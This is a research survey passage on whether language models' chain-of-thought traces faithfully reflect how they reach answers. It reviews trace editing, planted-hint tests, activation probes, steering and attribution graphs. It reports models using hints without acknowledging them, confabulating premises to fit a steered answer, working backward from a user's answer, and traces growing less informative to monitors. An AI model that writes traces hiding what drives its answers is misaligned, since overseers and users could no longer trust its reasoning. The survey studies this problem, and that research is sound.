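All these experiments change or remove a trace's content. Wang and Reid instead tried to keep the content fixed and change only the length. They were partly responding to a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, which found that longer steps in a prompt's solved examples raised accuracy, even when the steps were wrong.

Researchers had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, and a second, stronger model checked its judgments. The tested model wrote both traces, so nobody had to rewrite them.

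Matching the plans matters because models write more when they are having trouble with a problem. Qwen3-4B's longer traces were more often wrong when Wang and Reid ignored the plan, but not when they compared traces with the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models, excluding those that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, the longer version of a plan lowered accuracy on a set of competition problems by only 0.5 percentage points. DeepSeek's models gained about 2 points. Among their longer traces, those that did better than the shorter version more often used the extra tokens to check a result or try it out in the problem. Restating and elaborating made no difference in any group of models.

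They also rewrote traces in shorter and longer versions with the same facts, operations and results, and gave them to four models with the numbers hidden so that the models couldn't copy the answer. The longer versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In a related test with six models, they padded a short solution with fluent but irrelevant text, and accuracy stayed close to that of the short solution alone. A real explanation of about the same length as the padded version beat it by 2 to 25 points on every model.

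This is the best evidence in this group that content matters in ordinary pretrained models, but irrelevant text in the middle of a solution might distract a model and cancel any benefit from the extra passes. The models had no examples of how to use that text, unlike DeepSeek V3 in Brauer and colleagues' tests. Wang and Reid also can't rule out that extra computation helps. The two sets of findings are compatible if strong models can use spare positions for short calculations but depend on written results for longer ones. That would also explain why filler helps so much less than a chain of thought.

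### Intermediate steps that are not words

A trace could also have content that no reader can understand. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) built Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a system that produces such traces.

The last layer outputs a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Normally only the token chosen from it goes into the next pass as new input, so the bottom layer doesn't receive the vector's other information, including how close the other candidates were. Coconut instead feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. After several such steps, it returns to ordinary tokens and writes the answer.

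To train their system, Hao and colleagues built on a method by Yuntian Deng and others, which starts with written steps and removes them a few at a time. Baherwani and colleagues report that models trained with Deng's method solved more than half of the GSM8K word problems with no visible steps. Hao and colleagues replaced the steps with vectors. Their system did better than written steps on a logic task that requires searching through many possibilities, but worse on GSM8K.

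Unlike a dot, each of Coconut's vectors depends on the one before it, so the vectors can carry a calculation forward step by step, as written lines do for the five cups. Coconut therefore shows that serial intermediate steps can help without being in words. But it doesn't show that their content is unimportant, because the vectors are the only place the system can store its progress between steps.

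## Editing the trace and planting hints in the prompt

Although models can learn from bad traces, the answers of a model that already writes good ones may still depend on what those traces contain. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing a trace and checking whether the answer changes. They can also test whether a trace is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether it appears in the trace.

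### Four edits to a short trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four ways of editing a trace that later studies have borrowed. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces were short, averaging four sentences.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then had another model add a mistake to the trace, changing 24% to 20%, and let the original model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The prompt still contained the correct 24%, and 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was, so the altered line had clearly affected the answer.

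The researchers also cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. They gave the beginning of a trace to a model that hadn't seen the question, had it reword the text, and let the original model finish the trace. Finally, they replaced whole traces with dots.

The table shows how often the first two edits changed the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted the mistake. All numbers are percentages.

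| Test set | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12 | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

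The model depended on its trace for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. A model can depend on its trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

Rewording the traces left accuracy about the same, so the model probably wasn't storing information in its choice of words. Filler dots didn't improve its accuracy, though some newer models do benefit from filler.

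An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake. Up to a fifth of the inserted mistakes also weren't plausible. Lanham and colleagues note that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

The effect of editing a trace also depends on how the model writes it. In a companion study from 2023, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, models split each question into smaller ones and answered those first. The study reports that corrupting the trace then changed the models' answers much more often than it did with an ordinary chain of thought.

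### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with a trace than without one. On seven of the eight test sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from traces. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, traces changed fewer answers for larger models and for shorter sums.

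"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" concludes that larger models write less faithful traces on most of these tasks. This is plausible because a model that can add two numbers in one forward pass doesn't need to write out the steps. But a model that gets nearly everything right will give mostly the same answers with and without a trace, whether or not it uses the trace. On ARC Easy, the largest model scored 96% both ways, so at least 92% of its answers had to match. Inserting mistakes into the trace is a better test because a mistake pushes the model toward a different answer, though on ARC Easy the mistakes rarely changed the answer.

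### Replacing one sentence at a time

Reasoning models write much longer traces. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The traces came from ten hard math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

For each sentence, they had the model start again 100 times from the point just before it, writing a new sentence and everything that followed. They kept the runs in which the new sentence meant something different from the original. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that kept the original sentence:

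importance = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the model writes a different sentence, q(a) is the share when it keeps the original, and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose 90% of runs that keep a sentence end in 19 and 10% end in 20, while 30% of runs that replace it end in 19 and 70% end in 20. The importance of the sentence is then about 1.03. If replacing it didn't change these shares, the importance would be 0.

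One problem was to find how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first calculated 20, using four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 binary digits, and noted the conflict with 20. It then checked its arithmetic and found that the first 6 takes only three binary digits, 110, because a leading zero doesn't count.

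The model's chance of ending up with 19 rose sharply at sentence 13, before it had calculated anything. Cutting the trace there and forcing an answer doesn't show this, because the model has a plan but no result yet. Bogdan and colleagues found the same contrast across their traces. Sentences with calculations seemed to matter most when they forced immediate answers, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let the model continue. Once the plan was in place, the model would usually have done the calculation anyway.

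This is evidence that at least some uses of "wait" in traces like these affect the answer. The researchers chose problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong, and they ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer. They note that their measure can miss a sentence that matters if the model could reach the same answer by another route. In a separate check, they blocked later tokens from drawing on one sentence at a time. The effects correlated positively with those from the first method in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

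### Where the answer stops changing

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to forcing answers, this time after every sentence of a long trace. They report that in the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. In those queries, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change that lasted.

The 32% is an average across very different tasks. The table below gives the percentage of traces in which the forced answer never changed and, for the other traces, the percentage of tokens that came after the last change. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI, run here on its "high" reasoning setting.

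| Task | Qwen3-4B, never changed | Qwen3-4B, tokens after last change | GPT-OSS-20B, never changed | GPT-OSS-20B, tokens after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 35.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |
| Math with a numerical answer | 19.4 | 42.6 | 9.9 | 39.5 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 64.7 | 74.7 | 19.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 41.3 | 87.3 | 53.1 |

Choosing a tool from a fixed list almost never required a trace. On the math problems, the answer changed at least once in 81% of Qwen3-4B's traces and 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's. The paper's title therefore fits tool selection much better than mathematics. Even on math, around 40% of the tokens came after the answer last changed. On three harder test sets, including the 2026 AIME, that share ranged from about 32% to 67%.

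Those tokens may still have been useful. If a model checks its work and finds no error, the answer stays the same, but no one can know the check was unnecessary until the model has done it. Datta and colleagues tested this by training a rule that uses the model's activations to decide when to stop the trace. Cutting 500 tokens per query lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by less than 2%, and cutting 1,000 on the math problems lowered it by about 4%. So the later tokens rarely changed the outcome, but they sometimes corrected a wrong answer.

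### Before and after the decisive sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the model's confidence in its forced answer after each sentence. They call the sentence that raises it most the commitment boundary. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the boundary is the sentence with the largest value of

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 on competition math, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on one of the math sets, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to emerge at one sentence rather than gradually. The position of that sentence depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

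Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that had improved the answer. They dropped every question that the model got right without a trace, and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their results can therefore show what happens within traces that helped, but not how often a trace is useless from the start, which makes them hard to compare with the 32% that Datta and colleagues report.

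Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident in a different answer and later gave it up. Traces in which this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When GPT-OSS-20B solved the same math problem several times, it also tended to pass through the same temporary answers. We would expect this if the model were working on the problem in this part of the trace.

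To test how the two parts differ, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on the 2025 AIME by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they kept only the part of the trace before the boundary and corrupted it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only the part after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes past the boundary |
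|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly mattered more, but the comparison is uneven. A model with a corrupted ending still had an intact beginning, which was enough to produce the answer, while a model with a corrupted beginning had nothing else to use. Even so, corrupting half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using the later text even though it didn't need it. The paper's word for this part of the trace, "epiphenomenal", is therefore too strong.

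*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined text edits with readings of activations in nine open models on seven test sets. A model counted as committed once the probability of the correct answer, read from its activations, passed 0.3. On average, this measure matched whether the answer had already appeared in the text at about 62% of steps. At most of the remaining steps, the probability barely changed while the model kept writing.

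When the researchers replaced the text of such steps with text from elsewhere, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, less than when they replaced neighboring or random steps. This is good evidence that the answer didn't depend on what those steps contained. They also report that accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace at such a step than when they cut it at a random one. This is weaker evidence, because steps after the answer has settled tend to come late, so cutting there keeps more of the trace.

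Li and colleagues found larger differences between test sets than between models. Traces also tended to raise accuracy most where the timing of the text least matched that of the activations, though this result depended heavily on one planning test. A trace can therefore help a model reach an answer without showing when the model reached it.

### Planting a hint

Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on it, but not whether the trace leaves out other influences on the answer. To test for omissions, researchers add a known influence to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the trace mentions it.

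In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models solved multiple-choice examples with the options reordered so that the right one was always (A). *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that such features can strongly influence a chain of thought, which then misrepresents the reason for the answer by giving another justification and not mentioning the pattern. In a later post, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin adds that a chain of thought doesn't make a model transparent, because the process that writes the explanation is itself a black box.

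Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. They asked a model the same question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switched to the hinted option, it had probably used the hint. They found models often switched without mentioning the hint in their traces.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, using seven kinds of cue. When a cue switched R1's answer, R1 acknowledged it between 0% and 59% of the time, depending on the kind of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so at most 7% of the time for any kind. R1's traces were more faithful in this respect, but far from reliable.

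A larger study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined the trace and the user-facing answer separately in 12 open reasoning models. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model. The model acknowledged the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, in both the trace and the answer in about 32%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read the traces would therefore have seen an acknowledgment in almost nine cases out of ten, while someone who read only the answers would have seen one in about a third.

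### Right hints, wrong hints and different judges

These rates differ partly because the studies used different models and hints. They also depend on who judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint, which is usually another language model. Redwood Research repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and had two models judge the same R1 traces. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the traces much more faithful than Claude 3 Opus did. Claude 3 Opus's rating was close to the figure Chen and colleagues had published. Nobody can say which judge was right without an independent record of what R1 used to reach its answers.

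Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". Redwood Research found that every Claude model it tested still followed them, though newer ones did so less often. How often they did so depended heavily on the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user who suggested a wrong answer. But when black squares marked the correct option in ten solved examples and a wrong option in the real question, it chose that wrong option 24% of the time.

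All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference came from the experiment's design. Researchers can give a right hint only on questions that the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without using the hint. It then appears to have used the hint without acknowledging it. When Redwood removed the questions that a model sometimes solved unaided, the difference fell to 19 points.

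A plausible explanation for the rest is that the model can justify a right answer with a valid derivation, without mentioning the hint. No valid derivation leads to a wrong answer, so the model has little except the hint to justify one. If so, how often a model mentions a hint depends partly on whether it can justify the answer without it.

The right-hint results for most models come from only a few dozen questions. The companies behind the newest models show only summaries of their traces, so a trace may mention a hint that its summary leaves out. This affects one of the more striking results, that the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints but rarely acknowledged them. A human researcher designed the experiments and an automated system ran them. The researcher estimated about an 85% chance that the basic conclusions were right.

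### When leaving something out is unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every trace that omits a hint as unfaithful. It takes traces that fail the hint test and replaces each with three dots, leaving the hint in the prompt. It then scores the original trace as

F = 1 if the answer changes, and F = 0 if it stays the same

A trace with F = 1 contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint, which is a fair reason not to call it mere decoration. But "faithful" here means that the answer depends on the trace. Suppose a hint leads a model to evaluate option C, and the model then writes a calculation that leads it to answer C. Without the calculation it might have given a different answer, so the trace would pass this test. But a reader still wouldn't learn from the trace why the model had evaluated C.

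Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looked in ordinary prompts for clearly illogical steps that a model presents as normal. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 5 of 114 with it, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. These counts suggest that unfaithful traces occur without planted hints, but less often in reasoning models.

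An illogical step is unfaithful only if the model had some other basis for its answer; otherwise it may just be an error. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore asked each model, in a separate conversation, to judge its own steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking flagged all 13 confirmed questions, which they take as a sign that it was aware of the errors. But this is weak evidence that the model knew its steps were wrong when it wrote them, because it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions and might have flagged the 13 without recognizing their errors.

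### Traces that the task needs

In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Scott Emmons and colleagues each replied to the hint studies. Both found that when a hint is too complex to use without written steps, the steps appear in the trace. A model can use the hint "the answer is (A)" without mentioning it. But if the hint says that the right option is the cup that ends up in front after forty swaps of five cups, a model that has to write down the order as it goes will show in its trace that it is using the hint.

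This suggests a distinction between a trace that the task needs and one that only accompanies the answer. If the model can't get the answer without the written steps, changing them should change the answer, and leaving them out should reduce accuracy. If the model can get the answer without them, its written account may be true, partial or false, and the answer will be the same. Wang (2026) makes a similar distinction in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. He argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's hidden states, but accepts that written steps explain more when a task makes them essential to getting the answer.

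The distinction reconciles results that seem to conflict. In 2023, models needed the trace for algebra problems but not for grade-school science. Three years later, they often needed it for math problems but not for choosing a tool. Hint studies mostly use hints that models can follow without intermediate steps, so they test models on tasks where an incomplete trace doesn't hurt performance.

Whether a task needs a trace also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues' larger models could do sums in one pass that smaller models had to write out, and some recent models can do short calculations over filler tokens. Newer models may therefore write traces they don't need to reach the answer, even on tasks that required a trace a few years ago. This matters to monitors, the people or programs that read traces to check what a model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that traces had become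 less informative to monitors with GPT-6 Astra.

A model may also need only part of a trace. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, the model needed the part before the boundary but usually not the rest. A trace that the model needs can still be incomplete, for example by omitting a simple hint planted in the prompt.

One way to make a trace necessary is to have something other than the model carry out the steps. Lanham and colleagues describe a method in which the model writes a program and ordinary software runs it, so the answer certainly comes from the program. But they caution that this may not rule out post-hoc reasoning, since the model could arrive at an answer first and then write a program to produce it.

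## What a model's activations show about when the answer forms

Editing a trace can show whether the answer depends on it, but not when the answer first formed in the network. To find that out, researchers test whether a probe can predict the answer from the activations before the model has written any steps. If it can, the trace may be post-hoc.

### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the last token before the trace, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They tested five small chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, a conclusion followed from some premises, an action was socially acceptable, or a sentence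 about sports was plausible.

For each task, the researchers had the model answer 500 questions with a trace. They then averaged the activations at the colon, separately for the questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no". Their probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = mean before "yes" − mean before "no"

They scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations at the colon pointed in the direction w. They report the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random question the model answers "yes" has a higher score than a random question it answers "no". The AUC is 0.5 for a probe that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

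The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table gives averages over the five models. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced the model's trace with either dots or a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer.

| Task | AUC before the trace | Change in accuracy from writing a trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
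|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.91 | +9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | +9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

Cox and colleagues think the probes did worse on logical deduction because the models worked out those answers during the trace. This is plausible, but the results for individual models don't fit it well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from a trace on this task, 24 points, yet its answers were the easiest to predict before the trace (AUC 0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. Dots also changed few answers on this task, so a low AUC doesn't mean the model needed the trace.

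A successful probe may have found an initial answer that the model can still change. In the results on anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly, but a misleading trace changed that answer two times out of three. Without the misleading trace, the models would usually have kept their initial answer.

### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by steering along it at every token after the prompt. They pushed toward "no" on questions the model had correctly answered "yes", and vice versa. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same size at right angles to w.

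Steering along w often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering along random directions for every model and task. Random directions also had a considerable effect, with a flip rate that generally leveled off at around 50% as the researchers increased the steering strength, as one would expect from a model so disrupted that it guesses between two options. The gap between w and the random directions was widest in the two largest models, because random directions disrupted them less.

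Steering changed the traces as well as the answers. On one sports question, Gemma or Qwen would normally have produced a true premise and the correct answer. After steering toward "yes", the trace contained the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the new answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One steered model's trace included the premise that limes were the cheapest fruit, but its answer was that they were not.

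Another language model classified a random sample of 200 of these traces. It labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both false premises and a faulty conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that a model has to reason fairly well to invent a premise that fits a wrong answer, so steering can't simply have broken it. This is a good argument about the confabulated traces, but the 108 with both faults suggest that steering often damaged the reasoning.

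A larger problem is that the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed the last few tokens directly toward "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Until someone does that, the experiment shows that a direction found before the trace can change the answer, but not that a decision made before the trace normally determines it.

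### Reasoning models and harder questions

The chat models in this study had no special training to write long traces. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and got much weaker results. The AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace, though their steering method may not suit such models.

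Their probe may not suit larger reasoning models either. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through long traces from two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance. Attention probes, which learn which of the tokens so far to draw on and combine their activations, worked better. The researchers compared these probes with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the trace so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

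On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probes predicted the final answer accurately from the beginning of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually, along with the monitor. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference in how the two methods' accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its traces lagged noticeably behind its activations even on the hard questions.

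Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave R1's final answer a probability above 90% throughout. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. The trace mentioned the difference between the versions at step 38, and the probe switched to the right answer at about the same point.

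The first case doesn't prove that R1 had settled on an answer. R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a probe that detects the correct option will usually predict R1's answer, whether or not R1 has settled on it. But when Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's traces once the probe's confidence reached 95%, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. The rest of the trace therefore seldom mattered. Scalena and colleagues trained similar probes to detect whether a model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. These probes also worked on kinds of tasks they hadn't been trained on, and using them to stop early cut traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

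Boppana and colleagues also examined the moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or has an "aha", which Kambhampati and colleagues had dismissed in R1-Zero's case. In the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, such moments made up 2.0% of the steps, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. This is some evidence that these moments reflect real uncertainty, but it doesn't justify the paper's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Their timing was also inconsistent, since R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS-120B's tended to come before one.

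A trace can contain correct work that comes too late to affect the answer. In one case from Li and colleagues' study of performative traces, a 14-billion-parameter model had to find which of five students ran fastest on average. At the first step, the probability of the right student based on the model's activations was already 0.97. The model then calculated all five speeds correctly over ten more steps, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03.

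*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on the first few tokens of a trace can predict whether the solution will be correct, even among problems of similar difficulty. A model could carry this signal before it has an answer, just as a student can recognize a type of problem she usually gets right before solving it.

### Comparing the written calculation with the internal one

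Probes can find an answer without showing how the network reached it. The attribution graphs described earlier can sometimes show how it did, so researchers can compare the calculation a model writes out with the one it performs internally. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

For example, when Claude added 36 and 59, one path inside the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors. But Claude gave this explanation after the answer. If it had written out the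 carrying first, later passes could have used those lines, and the description might have been true.

In three other examples, the trace came before the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude computing the root, as it had written in its trace. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote down a value as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed no sign of the calculation. The third example also required a cosine, and the last step was to multiply it by 5 and round down. The user added that he had worked the problem out and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get that value.

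The backward trace would probably pass some of the tests in the previous section, since its arithmetic leads to 4 and changing the 0.8 might well change the answer. It is unfaithful because Claude chose the 0.8 to reach that answer. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares this to how Claude planned the rhyme with "rabbit", since in both cases it fixed the end first and then wrote something that led there. This is harmless in a poem, but in a calculation it makes a guess look like a calculated result.

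These examples show that all three kinds of trace occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the minority of prompts for which the method worked, and call them a biased sample. The finding that the model invented the cosine is also less certain than the other two, because the graphs leave out much of what the network does, possibly including a calculation of the cosine.

Another study of addition suggests that a network can represent a carry without using it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Developers had trained the first on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also by reinforcement learning. Dalton probed the first and third versions, and in both he could read the carries from the activations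 with linear probes.

Dalton then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, using problems where this should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Steering along the probe's direction failed. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap between two problems gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the third. Copying whole activations from one problem into another failed in all 64 attempts. The network may not use the carry, or may store it in a form these methods can't edit.

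The written carries had a clearer effect. When Dalton blocked the model from using a line that contained a carry, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked a random line, at least in the second and third versions. He also gave each version the traces written by the others. All three did best with traces from the version trained by reinforcement learning, so that version's advantage came from the traces it wrote rather than from how it used them. Dalton studied only completed traces, which excludes the cases where this version failed to stop.

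### Words a model could write but doesn't

Even a faithful trace leaves out most of what happens in the network. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of this hidden activity is in a form the model could put into words. Their method finds, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later.

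The method measures how a small change in the activations h at one layer affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix J, then converts the result into token probabilities as the network normally would:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to find what the model could say in many contexts, rather than what it is about to say in this one. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote the numbers, while "halfway" and "done" appeared in its activations. Neither word was in the prompt or the output.

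With these representations suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing it out. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. This training also improved its behavior when nobody interrupted it, but most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the related representations.

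This suggests that a model's unwritten and written steps can share a format, which would make it possible for a trace to describe the unwritten steps accurately. It also means that a trace can omit something the model was able to express. These experiments don't measure how often traces report what the method finds. In its basic form, the method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

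### Whether the reasoning is in the activations

In an April 2026 position paper, Wang uses evidence like this to argue for looking in the activations by default. He compares three hypotheses. The first, which he favors, is that most of the reasoning happens in a sequence of internal states, which the written trace only partly reflects or influences. The second is that most of the reasoning happens in the written trace. The third is that the extra computation explains most of the gain, whatever form it takes.

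He concedes much to the other two hypotheses. He says written steps matter most when ordinary software executes them, or when the system has to follow a written plan to find its sources. He supports the extra-computation hypothesis with Pfau and colleagues' filler tokens and methods that generate many attempts and pick the best. He cites unfaithful traces, and answers that probes can find before they appear in the text, as evidence against the second hypothesis. He argues against the third that extra computation can't explain why changing a few particular features improves a model's reasoning. He treats probe results alone as only suggestive, which seems right given Dalton's carries.

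Since most experiments change the text, the internal states and the amount of computation together, Wang compared methods of each type at equal cost. He used three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, on artificial tasks and on four standard test sets:

| Test set | What the setup added | Best type of method | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (math word problems) | Nothing | Changing internal states | 1.9 points |
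| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | The system had to follow a written search plan | Improving the written trace | 2.3 points |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | A checker chose among many attempts | More computation | 3.4 points |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | The system ran the code and chose among attempts | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

On the word problems, keeping the relevant internal state and corrupting the trace gave results 4.9 points better than keeping the trace and removing the internal state. On HotpotQA, keeping the trace and removing the internal state was better by 1.9 points.

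These results support Wang's view that the answer depends on the task, but they only weakly support a default. The written plan did best where he had made it a requirement, and extra attempts did best where he had added a checker to choose among them. Only one of the four standard test sets represents what he calls ordinary conditions, and it consists of school word problems, which strong models can often solve with little or no trace. Results for competition mathematics without a checker might be quite different. An accuracy gain from changing internal states also doesn't show that the model normally relies on those states more than on its text.

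A more basic objection is that a model's internal computation can't be cleanly separated from the text it writes, because every token it writes goes back in as input. If a model writes 51 while multiplying 17 by 23, its internal state contains 51 a few tokens later partly because the model wrote it down. The written trace can be part of the computation even if most of the computation happens inside the network.

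*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found some evidence of this effect using probes. In a small transformer that answered directly, probes could not read the final answer in the early layers, but it became clearer from layer to layer. In one that had written out its steps first, a probe could read the answer at every layer, so little was left to compute by the time the model answered. The answer was in the activations at that point because of the text the model had already written.

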